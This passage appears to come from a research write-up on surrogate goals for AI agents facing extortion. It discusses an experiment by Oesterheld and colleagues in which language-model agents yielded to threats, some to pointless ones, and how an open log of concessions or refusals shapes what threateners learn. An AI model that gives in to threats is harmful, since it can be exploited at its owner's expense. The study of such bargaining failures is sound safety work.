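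These results come from older models, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, refused to rewrite threats so often that the stepwise method gave usable answers in only 55 scenarios. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often models would give in to extortion by default, because some seemed inclined never to give in during early trials and the researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied behaviour. Other models gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. An agent that did this would be easy to exploit, and threateners would learn from a log of its concessions that they didn't need to threaten anything harmful.

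#### How readers would interpret a surrogate concession

A surrogate goal doesn't protect a target from the effects of an open log. A target that yields to a surrogate threat still hands over 10. If the goal works as intended, a reader of the log learns that the target also yields to ordinary threats, so the concession attracts as many further demands as any other.

Refusals are harder to interpret, because refusing a surrogate threat risks nothing that the owner cares about and so shows little resolve. Alice knows that Bob would do better if his agent refused every surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues emphasise that the surrogate goal has to be credible, but if the log shows several such refusals, Alice may conclude that the goal is a sham and return to ordinary threats.

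The log could also help to show that a surrogate goal is genuine, if its entries recorded whether each threat was ordinary or surrogate. Suppose that a target yields to 70% of ordinary threats. If its surrogate goal is genuine, it should also yield to about seven of ten surrogate threats. A target that secretly yields to only 30% of surrogate threats has a 15% chance of yielding to five or more. But the target has to concede about seven times to prove its sincerity, and other threateners can see every concession. Letting threateners inspect the agent's instructions would prove its sincerity with fewer concessions, provided that they could verify that those instructions were in use.

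An owner could also make its agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, to give threateners a reason to prefer the harmless kind. But as Oesterheld and colleagues note, a threatener that doesn't understand surrogate goals will keep making ordinary threats, and the target will refuse more of them than its owner would have wanted.

Some threateners wouldn't accept the substitute. A kidnapper that wants publicity, or a rival that gains customers when the target's servers fail, benefits from the harm itself. Real disputes can also be hard to translate into a harmless version. Bob might respond to hostile advertisements by running favourable ones, but he has no obvious equivalent if Alice burns money instead. A threat may also affect a third agent that its harmless version would not.

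Every threat in the experiment came from a prewritten scenario, so whether a threatener would choose to burn its money remains untested. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.
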